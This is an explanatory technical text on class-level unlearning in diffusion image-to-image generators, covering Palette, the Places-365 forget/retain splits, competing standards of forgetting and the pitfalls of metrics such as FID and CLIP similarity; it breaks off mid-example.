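# Class-level unlearning in diffusion image generators

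## Image-to-image diffusion models and what it means to forget a class

Class-level unlearning changes a trained image generator so that it can no longer produce certain classes of image, such as lighthouses, but still produces others, such as kitchens. The aim is to avoid retraining the generator, which is usually expensive. The *forget set* contains images of the unwanted classes, and the *retain set* contains images of the classes whose quality should be protected. The generator is called the *original model* before the change and the *unlearned model* after it.

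The effect of forgetting a class is easiest to see in an *image-to-image model*, which takes a picture and returns a completed or altered version. For example, if we cut the middle out of a photograph of a lighthouse, we can see whether the model fills the hole with a lighthouse.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) presented the method in the form that later image-to-image work builds on. The first half of the method does the reverse of generation, degrading good photographs by adding noise.

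Take a photograph y, a grid of pixel values. Noise goes on in T small steps (Ho and colleagues used 1,000). Each step shrinks the current picture slightly and adds a little static, drawn at random for every pixel from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution:

yₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · yₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

Here yₜ is the picture after t steps, and βₜ is the variance of the noise that step t adds. Ho and colleagues raised βₜ in a straight line from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so nobody has to run the steps one at a time. For any t,

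yₜ = √γₜ · y + √(1 − γₜ) · ε

where ε is a single draw of Gaussian noise the size of the picture, and γₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The number γₜ measures how much of the photograph is left. On that schedule the photograph's weight, √γₜ, is down to about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, which is static for all practical purposes.

A neural network f with adjustable weights θ then receives the noisy picture and the step number, and outputs an estimate of ε. The *diffusion loss* is its average squared error:

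L(θ) = E ‖ f_θ(yₜ, t) − ε ‖²

The double bars denote the sum, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the estimated and true noise. E is the average over the randomly drawn photograph y, step t (all steps equally likely) and noise ε. Training repeatedly draws these three, computes the error, and adjusts θ slightly to reduce it, until the error stops falling.

This loss simplifies the version derived from theory, in which each step has its own weight. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far generated pictures lie from real ones, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They attribute this to the simpler loss putting less emphasis on nearly clean pictures, which leaves the network more capacity for heavily noised ones. The network presumably sets the layout of a scene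 during the heavily noised steps and only refines fine detail in the later ones.

To generate, one starts from pure noise and walks back:

yₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( yₜ − [(1 − αₜ)/√(1 − γₜ)] · f_θ(yₜ, t) ) + σₜ · z

with αₜ = 1 − βₜ, z a fresh draw of noise (zero at the very last step) and σₜ its size. In words: subtract a portion of the estimated noise, rescale, put back a smaller dose of new noise, repeat. After a thousand rounds there is a picture. One network with one set of weights does the work at every step.

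A diffusion network can estimate the noise in a partly noised image of a lighthouse well because its weights encode regularities about coasts and towers, mixed with regularities about everything else in the training set. The weights have no separate entry for each class that could be deleted, so forgetting a class requires further training or some other intervention on the network.

### Palette

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Palette*, made the diffusion model into an image-to-image model by giving the network a second picture to look at. Write x for the damaged picture and y for the intact one. The loss becomes

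E ‖ f_θ(x, √γ · y + √(1 − γ) · ε, γ) − ε ‖²

The new symbol, x, is the damaged picture. It enters the network together with the noisy picture, stacked like extra color channels, so the network has a noise-free copy of the undamaged parts at every denoising step. The network also receives the noise level γ directly, in place of a step number.

Saharia and colleagues trained Palette on four tasks: coloring gray photographs, *inpainting* (filling a hole), *uncropping* (extending a picture past its border) and repairing damage from heavy JPEG compression. The architecture and the loss are the same for all four, and only the way of making x from y changes. For inpainting, they fill the hole in x with Gaussian noise, compute the loss only on the missing pixels, and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged at generation time. Several fillings usually fit the same surroundings, and the model samples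 one of them. They also tried absolute error, but the pictures were about as good and less varied, so they kept squared error.

Palette does not take a class label as input. Saharia and colleagues adapted its network from a class-conditional one and removed the label input. An operator who wants Palette to stop generating lighthouses therefore has no label to block. The only sign that the missing region of an image contained a lighthouse is the sea and rock around it, so unlearning has to change how the model responds to surroundings of that sort.

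Uncropping in Palette means extending a picture outward. *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses *center uncropping* for the reverse, removing the middle of a picture and having the model fill it in, which Saharia and colleagues would call inpainting. Center uncropping is the main test for image-to-image unlearning. Li and colleagues ran it on an open re-implementation of Palette, already trained on the 365 scene classes of the Places-365 dataset.

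Their larger hole is 128 pixels square in a picture 256 pixels square, a quarter of the area. Saharia and colleagues had tested Palette on a hole of the same size. On scene photographs from the Places2 dataset, the completed pictures had an FID of 11.9, compared with 11.4 for untouched photographs. Three quarters of each completed picture is still the original photograph, which improves the score. Even so, Palette is very good at completing pictures, which is the ability unlearning is supposed to break.

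### The U-Net

Both models use a U-Net, named for the U shape of its diagram. Its first half, the *encoder*, processes the picture in stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before and with more numbers describing each location. In Palette, the lowest resolution is 8 by 8. The second half, the *decoder*, raises the resolution through the same steps until the output is the size of the picture.

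*Skip connections* copy the encoder's output at each resolution straight to the decoder stage of the same size. Fine detail, such as the exact edge of a rock, therefore doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck at the bottom of the U. Palette's U-Net also has self-attention layers on its coarser grids, which let every part of the picture influence every other part. When Saharia and colleagues tried inpainting without these layers, FID rose from 7.4 to about 8, even though the replacement networks had more parameters. Limiting attention to blocks of the picture was even worse, with an FID of 9.4. So the model seems to use the whole scene to fill a hole, not only the pixels at the rim.

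Li and colleagues write an image-to-image model as D(E(x)), where the encoder E turns the damaged picture x into internal vectors and the decoder D turns those vectors into an output. In a U-Net, the decoder receives vectors from every stage of the encoder. If an unlearning method altered only the bottom of the U, the skip connections would still carry the old information, and the decoder might rebuild a fair part of the scene from it. Li and colleagues therefore join the outputs of all the encoder's stages into one long vector and work on the whole of it when they retrain the encoder.

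### Machine unlearning and the retrained model

*Machine unlearning* removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The legal motive is the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws. Deleting a photograph from a database does not remove what a network has learned from it. The safety motive is to stop generators from producing violent or pornographic pictures. Li and colleagues mention this use, but they tested their method only on standard photograph collections and list the lack of such tests among their limitations.

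The usual standard for unlearning is the *retrained model*, which has the same architecture and training procedure as the original but is trained from scratch on data that never included the forget set. *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard to divide unlearning methods into two kinds. *Exact unlearning* removes the data as completely as retraining would, generally by retraining at least in part. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights, aiming for a model that performs much like the retrained one. All the methods for diffusion models discussed so far are approximate.

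The reason is the amount of computing that retraining requires. Saharia and colleagues trained each Palette model for a million steps on 1,024 pictures at a time, so the network processed about a billion pictures, counting repeats. Li and colleagues report that unlearning fifty scene classes took an hour and a half on one server with eight graphics processors. The computing required also makes it hard to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, so researchers reason about retrained diffusion models but have rarely examined them. Varshney and Torra (2025), in *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention*, trained a reference model without the forget set, but only for a small autoencoder (a plain encoder and decoder, with no diffusion) on CIFAR-10. They skipped the comparison for their diffusion model because they lacked the computing resources.

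### One photograph, one class, one word

"Forget the lighthouse" can mean three things.

If a photographer withdraws one picture of a lighthouse, thousands of other lighthouse pictures stay in the training set, so a model retrained without hers would still fill in lighthouses well, including hers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gives scores for an image classifier retrained without a random 30% of its images. It scored 0.47 on the removed images, 0.93 on the images it was retrained on, and 0.55 on an ordinary test set. A model that has completely forgotten single images thus handles them about as well as any other new image. Varshney and Torra expect the same of generators. Because output quality can't show whether a single image's influence is gone, they plant an artificial mark in the images beforehand and look for it in the output.

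Forgetting the class means removing every lighthouse photograph from the training data. The retrained model then has no lighthouses to generalize from, although it still has cliffs, harbors and church towers, so we can reasonably expect its output to change. Li and colleagues work at this class level, with 50 of the Places-365 classes to forget and 50 others to keep.

The last possibility concerns a generator that takes text. A user types "a lighthouse at dusk", and the operator wants the model to stop generating lighthouses in response. Feng and colleagues call this concept erasure and give "Van Gogh" (a style) and "Musk" (a person) as typical targets. The target is anything the model generates from the word, including engravings of lighthouses and lighthouses on souvenir mugs, and the operator may never list any training images. A model like Palette takes no text, so its forget set has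 to be a set of images.

### Two standards of success

Even when the goal is to unlearn a class, researchers disagree about which of two standards a successful result should meet.

By the *reconstruction standard*, the model has forgotten a class when it can no longer rebuild the class's images from a part of them. Li and colleagues put it informally: a model has truly unlearned an image when it cannot faithfully reconstruct it from partial information. Their formal version compares the outputs of the original and the unlearned model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are the same and has no upper limit:

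- on the retain set, make D(original outputs ‖ unlearned outputs) as small as possible;
- on the forget set, make D(original outputs ‖ unlearned outputs) as large as possible.

Maximizing the distance from a given distribution does not determine a single output, since infinitely many distributions are infinitely far from it. Li and colleagues choose Gaussian noise as the target, and Feng and colleagues keep both that target and the goal of maximizing the distance.

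The *retraining standard* counts a class as forgotten when the model behaves as if it had never seen the class. Given any damaged picture of a forgotten scene, its outputs should follow the same distribution as those of a model retrained without that class. Varshney and Torra hold this view because, they argue, a model that never saw a class would still apply general patterns to it rather than produce noise. Their formula is looser and omits the comparison with a retrained model. It requires only that outputs on the forget set differ from the original model's by at least some threshold λ, a condition that noise would easily meet.

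Suppose lighthouses are in the forget set, and we remove the central quarter of a photograph with a lighthouse in the middle. The rest of the photograph shows sea on the left, rocks along the bottom, sky, and the corner of a keeper's cottage. The original model fills the gap with a white tower that has a lantern room and is perhaps a little slimmer than the real one.

Under the reconstruction standard as Li and colleagues formalize it, the ideal unlearned model returns the same sea, rocks and sky around a square of static. Under the retraining standard, the ideal result is an ordinary-looking picture with the wrong content in the square. The rocks might rise into a headland, or the cottage might have a second gable. Varshney and Torra show fillings of this kind from a VQ-GAN, a different type of image generator, and describe them as "visually plausible but semantically inaccurate". They add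 that a retrained model would do the same. This is probably true, but they had no retrained VQ-GAN for comparison.

The false headland meets the informal wording of the reconstruction standard, because it does not faithfully reconstruct a lighthouse. But it falls short of the formal objective, which keeps rewarding distance from the original output until the picture is noise. Noise fails the retraining standard, because a generator trained only on photographs of scenes would not be expected to produce it from a photograph of a coast.

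The two standards conflict more when the hole is smaller. If a hole 64 pixels square, a sixteenth of the picture, falls on the shaft of the lighthouse with white wall visible above and below, almost any competent model would continue the wall across the gap, whether or not it had been trained on lighthouses. Varshney and Torra's forgotten images come out close to the originals when the hole is small, which is correct behavior by the retraining standard but a failure to forget by the reconstruction standard.

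The appropriate standard depends on why someone wants the class removed. An operator who wants to prevent a certain kind of image needs a model that cannot generate it. The retraining standard does not guarantee this, because a model retrained without lighthouse images might still combine white towers and lamps into something very like a lighthouse. The retraining standard is more useful to a person whose photographs were in the training data. A model that outputs noise only for lighthouse scenes must still, in some form, distinguish them from other scenes.

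The reconstruction standard is appealing in practice because anyone with the original model and some photographs can check it. A single paper often uses both standards. Feng and colleagues describe approximate unlearning as getting close to a retrained model, but their formal goal is a model that cannot produce satisfactory results on the forget set.

Generators that don't start from a partial picture need a different check, usually running a classifier on their outputs. *UNO* (2025) first tests whether its models stop generating samples that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, then uses attacks to probe what the weights still encode. The classifier check is looser than either standard because the square of static and the false headland could both pass it.

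## Choosing the classes to forget and the classes to keep

A test of class-level unlearning starts with choosing which classes the model should forget, which it should keep and what to do with the rest. Li and colleagues made these choices for Places-365, and Feng and colleagues adopted nearly the same design.

### Places-365

*Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of more than ten million photographs, each labelled with one scene category. A scene category is an environment that a human body fits into, including closets and showers. The list of categories comes from an older dataset, SUN, whose makers narrowed 70,000 dictionary terms to 900 places that could complete the phrase "I am in a ...". They merged synonyms and split terms that cover places that look different, such as the inside and outside of a church.

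In the first of four labeling steps, Zhou and colleagues combined each category name with 696 adjectives ("messy kitchen", "misty coast") and ran the phrases through image search engines, which returned about 60 million pictures. In the second, paid workers reviewed the results one category at a time and marked each picture "yes" or "no". The researchers made "no" the default answer because they expected more than half of the results to be wrong. A second pass over the accepted pictures, with "yes" as the default, removed another quarter.

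Third, they trained a classifier on the accepted photographs, ran it on the 53 million leftover pictures and sent those it classified most confidently back to the workers. This added about 3 million pictures. Fourth, they dealt with categories that were too alike. They merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, such as ski lodge and ski resort, and found 53 more pairs that the workers had mixed up, including pond and lake, and volcano and mountain. For these 53 pairs, they asked the workers whether each picture showed one category, the other or neither.

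Places-365 consists of 365 of the larger categories. Its standard version has 1,803,460 training photographs, between 3,068 and 5,000 per class.

Some boundaries between categories remained unclear. Zhou and colleagues show a row of photographs that runs from open field to closed forest with no obvious point of change. Their best classifiers ranked the right category first for only about 55% of test photographs and in the top five for 85%. The winner of a 2016 contest, with far more training data, reached 91% on the top-five measure. Better networks can close part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because many answers counted as errors are reasonable. For a photograph labelled chalet, the first guess was ski resort. Zhou and colleagues suggest that top-guess accuracy may be ill-defined for many scenes, since several labels can fit one picture equally well.

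### The standard split

Li and colleagues set up their diffusion experiment as follows:

1. Start from a model trained on all 365 classes.
2. Draw 50 classes at random for the forget set and another 50 for the retain set. The remaining 265 are the *untouched classes*: the model has learned them, but they are in neither set.
3. Take 5,000 training photographs from each chosen class, which makes 250,000 to forget and 250,000 to retain.
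4. Train for three passes, with equal numbers of forget and retain photographs in every batch.
5. Test on 100 validation photographs per class, or 5,000 for each set.

In the standard version, 5,000 is the most photographs any class has, so if they used that version, some classes must have supplied fewer. The dataset paper gives only 50 validation photographs per class, not 100. The dataset catalog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, repeats the figure of 50 but lists 36,500 validation files, which is 100 per class. Feng and colleagues report 500 validation photographs per class, five times as many as that set contains. The two papers therefore tested on different photographs, even though both describe 50 random classes against 50 others.

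Step 4 uses equal batches so that the sizes of the two sets do not determine the balance between forgetting and retaining. Suppose an operator wants to forget one class and keep nine, with the same number of photographs in each. Batches drawn from all the photographs together would be about nine-tenths retain photographs, and the push toward forgetting would be weak. With equal batches, the balance depends on the weight the operator gives to each aim. If retain photographs are scarce, the operator can repeat them. In one experiment with 100 forget photographs per class and five retain photographs per class, Li and colleagues used each retain photograph twenty times.

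The ImageNet version has the same form. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are mostly objects and animals, such as mopeds and goldfish. Li and colleagues forget 100 of them, retain another 100 and leave 800 untouched, with 100 training and 50 validation photographs per class. They use this split for the VQ-GAN and the *masked autoencoder* (a network trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture), neither of which is a diffusion model.

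Experiments on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, usually remove one class and keep the other nine. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) removes the ship class from generators that produce an image in a single step. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) removes one class at a time from a diffusion model and uses FID to check the image quality of the retained classes.

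The table compares these splits with a 2026 experiment on dog breeds, described below. The last column gives the chance that the class most like a forgotten one is in the retain set, assuming a random draw.

| Dataset | Forget | Retain | Untouched | Chance that the nearest neighbor is retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 | 50 | 50 | 265 | 14% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
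| ImageNet dogs | half the breeds | the other half | everything except dogs | about 50% |

### What a random draw leaves out

Drawing classes at random stops researchers from choosing ones that are easy to forget. It also spreads the forget set over very different places, so a good average result can't come from just one easy kind of scene.

The drawback is that the draw seldom tests the hardest cases. If pond goes into the forget set, lake has a 14% chance of being retained and a 73% chance of being untouched. Even if all 53 confusable pairs survived into Places-365, an average draw would split only two of them between the forget and retain sets. Ten or eleven would have one class forgotten and the other untouched. So the classes that unlearning is most likely to damage mostly go unscored.

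Li and colleagues show one pair of similar classes in their ImageNet results, two kinds of fish, one to be forgotten and the other kept. The unlearned VQ-GAN filled in the retained fish and returned noise for the forgotten one. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a row or two of sample pictures chosen by the researchers rather than a measurement across many pairs.

*Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* deliberately tests classes similar to the one it forgets. On ImageNet, it forgets goldfish and compares pictures of nine other aquatic animals before and after unlearning. Each pair is generated from the same starting noise, so differences between the two pictures come from the change in the model. The comparison classes are well chosen, but readers still have to judge the differences by eye.

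Choosing classes at random doesn't guarantee that the forget and retain groups are equally easy for the model. Before unlearning, the masked autoencoder of Li and colleagues had an FID of 56.7 on the retain classes and 84.1 on the forget classes. A reader who saw only the scores after unlearning might mistake some of this gap for forgetting. Each group's score after unlearning has to be compared with its score under the original model, and several random draws would be better than one.

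The larger problem is that the retain set covers only fifty classes, 14% of those the model learned. During unlearning, the retain photographs preserve the model's behavior on those fifty, and any benefit to other classes is a side effect. Protecting kitchens probably helps dining rooms, since both have tables, windows and indoor light, but it may do little for ice floes. The standard test scores only the forget and retain classes, so a model that had lost all 265 other classes would score the same as one that had lost none.

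The CIFAR-10 design has no such gap, because every class is either forgotten or scored, but this also means it can't show what happens to a class that nobody protected. It also assumes that the operator still has photographs of everything the model should keep, which is easy with ten classes and much harder for a generator trained on a large part of the web. Few of the ten classes look alike. A ship is easy to tell from a frog, and the closest to a real test would be forgetting cats while keeping dogs, or forgetting trucks while keeping cars.

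### Splitting the dogs

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses a harder split, randomly assigning half of ImageNet's dog classes to the forget set and the other half to the retain set. The random assignment ensures that any preference for certain breeds is unrelated to which set a breed is in. Every forgotten breed has many close relatives among the retained ones, so a crude method that damages the model's ability to generate dogs in general would noticeably worsen the retain scores.

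Their generator takes a class label, so it doesn't have to work out which breed to draw. The same split would be much harder for an image-to-image model. Suppose we cut a beagle out of the middle of a photograph and leave a lawn and a garden fence. Basset hounds also sit on lawns, so unless an ear or a tail is still in view, the surroundings carry almost no information about the breed, and no method could forget beagles and still restore basset hounds. Scenes are better suited to center uncropping, since the edge of a harbor photograph usually looks like a harbor.

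Another limitation of the dog split is that Merchant and Levy report scores only for dog classes, so the experiment tests how unlearning affects closely related classes but not how it affects unrelated ones such as mopeds.

*UNO* instead varies how similar the forgotten class is to the class the model should generate in its place. One experiment replaces golden retrievers with labrador retrievers, which look similar, and another replaces them with mopeds. Both replacements succeeded, which is evidence that this similarity matters little. The results don't show whether the model still generates neighboring breeds as well as before.

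### A creek in a forest

One photograph can also belong to two scene categories, which is mostly not a problem with dog breeds. Zhou and colleagues show a validation photograph labeled creek for which their classifier gave broadleaf forest a probability of 0.31, forest path 0.21 and creek 0.09. If the draw put creek in the forget set and broadleaf forest in the retain set, this photograph could belong in both.

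Here are four photographs one might find in the two classes:

| Photograph | A creek? | A broadleaf forest? | In the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream crossing an open meadow | yes | no | water |
| Stream running through the center of a wood | yes | yes | water |
| Wood with a stream along the bottom edge | yes | yes | tree trunks |
| Wood with no water in sight | no | yes | tree trunks |

The second and third photographs belong to both categories, but Places-365 gives each picture a single label. The label depends a good deal on which search found the picture. A worker checking results for "creek" only had to decide whether the picture showed a creek, and a worker checking "forest" might have accepted a nearly identical picture as a forest. The later "A, B or neither" question covered only the confusable pairs that Zhou and colleagues had noticed.

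Labels can put one photograph of a creek in a wood in the forget set and a nearly identical one in the retain set. When the middle of each photograph is removed for unlearning, training pushes the model to stop filling in the creek in the first and to keep filling it in for the second, although the two inputs are almost the same. No setting of the weights satisfies both demands. The model may get worse at completing some ordinary forest pictures, or it may still fill in some creeks. Either result counts against the unlearning method, although the labels are at fault.

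The third photograph is odder still because its missing middle contains only tree trunks. Under the forget label, the model has to fail to fill in this patch of forest, but it must still fill in a similar patch in the fourth photograph. Only the stream at the bottom edge distinguishes the two photographs.

This conflict is strongest under the reconstruction standard and weaker under the retraining standard. A model retrained without the creek class would still learn from forest photographs that contain streams, so it would probably put a decent stream in the second picture. Under the retraining standard, a good stream there is correct.

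An experimenter could put overlapping categories on the same side, or remove the shared photographs from both sets. Both options require knowing which photographs are shared, which can be determined when each picture has several labels but not when it has only one. *UNO* uses CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with a separate label for each attribute, to forget the composite class "male with dark hair", defined as male and either black-haired or brown-haired. These labels show which pictures belong to the forgotten class and which share only one of its attributes.

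### When the retain images are gone

All of these designs assume that the operator still has photographs of the classes to keep. Li and colleagues point out that data-retention policies can prevent this. A company may have licensed photographs for a fixed period, or promised to delete its users' pictures after training. A request to forget a class can arrive years after the photographs are gone, while the model is still in use.

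A *proxy retain set* replaces the real retain photographs with images from the untouched classes. For Places-365, it contains as many photographs as the forget set, drawn at random from the other 265 classes. With 250,000 photographs, that is roughly 940 per class on average. The hope is that a model that preserves its performance on a wide range of other scenes will also preserve it on the fifty retain classes. On those same fifty classes, the completed pictures were somewhat worse than with the real retain set.

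The proxy experiment also gives some indirect evidence about the gap in the standard test. Unlearning in this run never uses the fifty retain classes, so their scores show how a class fares when its own photographs aren't used, as with the 265 untouched classes in the standard split. The scores probably overstate how well those 265 classes fare, though, because the proxy set covers far more kinds of scene than fifty retained classes do.

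It is also more lenient than a real deletion rule. The proxy photographs come from the model's training dataset, so a rule strict enough to remove the retain photographs would probably remove the proxies too. An operator would then have to collect substitutes elsewhere, with different cameras, framing and subjects.

Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs the original photographs in the forget set, which may well be the first that an operator has to delete. This is less serious for a whole class than for one person's pictures, since new photographs of lighthouses, for example, are easy to find and should represent the class about as well as the old ones.

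## Measuring forgetting and retained quality

Researchers score an unlearned model on its completions of retained scenes, which should be as good as before, and of forgotten scenes, which should be bad or at least different. They usually apply the same few measures to both sets, counting high quality as success on retained scenes and as failure on forgotten ones. Most of these measures were designed to rank generators by picture quality, so a low score is imperfect evidence of forgetting.

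### Fréchet inception distance

FID compares two collections of pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an older family of image generators. Each picture goes through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the calculation keeps the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the network computes just before it picks a label. Each collection then has a mean vector M and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

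FID = ‖M₁ − M₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula shrinks to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real photographs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the generated ones. The FID is (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 9 + 1 = 10. The 9 comes from the difference in the average picture, and the 1 from the difference in how much the pictures vary.

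After unlearning, the FID from real photographs should stay the same on the retain set and, at least under the reconstruction standard, rise on the forget set.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs in six ways. They added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and specks, and mixed ImageNet pictures into a collection of faces. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage every time, as a measure of quality should. It is less helpful for measuring forgetting, because a high FID on lighthouse scenes could come from static, blur, black squares or good pictures of something else.

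### Inception score

The inception score needs only the generated pictures and a classifier:

IS = exp( E KL( p(label | picture) ‖ p(label) ) )

Here p(label | picture) is the classifier's label probabilities for one picture, p(label) is the average of these over all the pictures, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is the average over pictures. With two labels, a generator scores 2 if half its pictures show one class, half show the other, and the classifier is certain about every picture. It scores 1 if every picture shows the same class, or if the classifier gives both labels equal probability for every picture.

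After unlearning, the Inception Score should stay high on the retain set and fall on the forget set. Heusel and colleagues object that it does not compare generated images with real photographs. A model that has forgotten certain scenes can therefore still score high on the forget set if it completes them as a convincing variety of other scenes. The score is also useless when the forget set is a single class. An original model that draws lighthouses perfectly already scores close to 1 on them, which is the lowest possible value, so unlearning cannot lower the score much further.

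The inception score can miss a large change even with fifty forgotten classes. When Li and colleagues cut a 64-by-64-pixel hole in each image, unlearning raised the diffusion model's FID on forgotten scenes from 6.0 to 39.8 but lowered the inception score only from 11.2 to 10.7. The classifier could presumably still recognize most scenes from the fifteen-sixteenths of each image outside the hole.

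The scores also depend on the classifier. Li and colleagues computed the inception score with a scene classifier on Places-365 and with Inception-v3 on ImageNet, which puts the two sets of scores on different scales. They computed FID with Inception-v3 on both datasets, so their FID for scenes depends on features learned mostly from objects and animals.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and it turns any picture into a vector that reflects its content. The similarity of two pictures with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

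similarity = a · b / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

The cosine similarity between two images' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The researcher compares each completed picture with its own reference image, usually the original photograph, and averages the results. This pairwise comparison can detect when a model produces good pictures of the wrong scenes in the right proportions, which FID can't. The average similarity should stay high on the retain set and fall on the forget set.

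In their main text, Li and colleagues describe comparing completed pictures with real photographs, but in their appendix they seem to compare the unlearned model's outputs with the original model's. The scores must come from comparisons with real photographs, because the original masked autoencoder scores 0.73 on the retain set. A masked autoencoder fills a given hole the same way every time, so comparing the original model's outputs with themselves would give a score of exactly 1.

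In center uncropping, CLIP similarity never falls very far because the image around the hole is unchanged. With the larger hole, the diffusion model's score on forgotten scenes fell from 0.89 to 0.69, and much of that 0.69 must come from the real part of each photograph.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem for the VQ-GAN by keeping only the filled-in square and having the original model draw new surroundings to fit it. If the square still held traces of the forgotten class, the new surroundings should have suited that class. On retained classes, similarity to the real photographs was 0.37 whether the original or the unlearned model had filled the square. On forgotten classes, it was 0.49 with the original model's square and 0.28 with the unlearned model's. This is better evidence than the ordinary score because no part of the real photograph remains to raise the similarity.

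### Forgotten-class rate and "unlearning accuracy"

The *forgotten-class rate* is the most direct of the measures:

rate = (generated pictures that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class) / (all pictures generated from forget-set inputs)

For a generator that takes labels or text, evaluators request the forgotten class and measure the share of pictures that a classifier still assigns to it. This share should fall to near zero, or to the level of a retrained model. On the retain set, they measure accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to the requested class, which should hold steady.

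The forgotten-class rate is only as reliable as the classifier used to measure it. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. It correctly identified the style of 85.4% of real test paintings but only 56.7% of pictures from a text-to-image model that had also been trained on WikiArt. A low forgotten-class rate from such a classifier could reflect its usual failure to recognize the style. Scene classification has the same problem, given the low top-guess accuracy on Places-365, so the original model's rate is needed for comparison with the unlearned model's.

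A classifier also has to choose a label, even when an image shows no recognizable object. Zhang and colleagues examined images from models that had been made to forget an object with ESD, a method that steers a text-to-image model away from a chosen concept. The images had no clear object in them and looked vaguely like waves or foliage, so the classifier mostly labeled them "Sea" or "Trees". For nearly every object, those labels counted as successful forgetting. ESD scored noticeably worse when the object to forget was the sea, apparently because its outputs still looked like waves.

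Papers report the rate under the name *unlearning accuracy*, or UA, and disagree about what it means:

- For Zhang and colleagues, it is the share of pictures that the classifier does not assign to the forgotten class, so high is good.
- Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, also report an error rate, so high is good.
- Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, use the plain accuracy on the forget set, so low is good. They warn readers that other papers do the reverse.
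- Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define it as the share that the classifier does assign to the forgotten concept. But their results mark high values as good and repeat figures from Zhang and colleagues, so the definition is evidently a slip.

Image classifiers retrained without one CIFAR-10 class never predict that class. Xuan and Li score this as an unlearning accuracy of 0, while Tai and colleagues score it as 100.

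None of these measures can establish forgetting from the forget set alone, because a model so damaged that it returns static for every input would score well on all four. Its forget-set FID would be very high, its CLIP similarity would be very low, and its forgotten-class rate would be about zero. Its inception score would be close to 1, because a classifier makes nearly the same prediction for every image of static.

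In CIFAR-10 experiments by Tai and colleagues, one comparison method had an unlearning accuracy of 98.89%, slightly above the retrained model's 98.39%. But its FID on the classes it was supposed to keep was 343, against 16.7 for the retrained model.

### The number of pictures

Li and colleagues report a retain-set FID of 15.0 for their unlearned VQ-GAN in the main results, which used 5,000 pictures, and 92.7 in a later experiment, which used 500. The hole size and the weight on forgetting were the same in both. The masked autoencoder's FID also rose between the two experiments, from 59.9 to 115.9.

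FID is biased upward when it is computed from few images. Even if a generator is perfect and its true FID is zero, the mean features of N generated images will differ slightly from the true mean. FID squares this difference, so errors in either direction raise the score, by an average of σ²/N for a feature with variance σ². The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate because it describes 2,048 features, but 500 images can differ from their average in at most 499 independent directions.

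Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, worked out the general case. To a good approximation,

expected FID from N pictures = true FID + K/N

K depends on the generator, so using the same N for two models doesn't make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two generators of identical design and found that which one had the lower FID depended on how many images they used to compute it. To correct for this, they compute FID at several values of N, plot the results against 1/N, and extend the straight line to 1/N = 0.

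This applies to before-and-after comparisons because an unlearned model is a different generator from the original. After unlearning, the VQ-GAN scores 15 on retained classes and 83 on forgotten ones, a gap far too large for a change in K to matter. But the diffusion model's retain-set FID rose only from 12.2 to 13.4, and a change in K could account for part of that.

The inception score has the opposite bias and is too low when calculated from few pictures. A small test therefore exaggerates forgetting on both measures and makes the retained classes look worse than they are.

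Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the VQ-GAN's 92.7. Average CLIP similarity isn't biased by sample size, yet on the retain set it fell from 0.74 to 0.65 for the VQ-GAN and rose from 0.72 to 0.80 for the masked autoencoder. Averages over 500 pictures shouldn't change that much by chance, so something else must have differed between the two evaluations.

FIDs also vary with the software used to resize images. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) explains that common image libraries shrink pictures in slightly different ways, some of which leave jagged artifacts, and that these choices can produce vastly different FIDs. FIDs are therefore safest to compare only within one paper.

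### Distance from what?

An FID also depends on the reference images, which can be real photographs, the original model's outputs or a retrained model's outputs.

This invented example uses a single feature that represents how tower-like a picture is. The standard deviation is 1 for every set of images, so only the means matter. The mean is 3 for real lighthouse photographs, 2 for the original model's completions, 0 for a retrained model's completions, and −5 for static.

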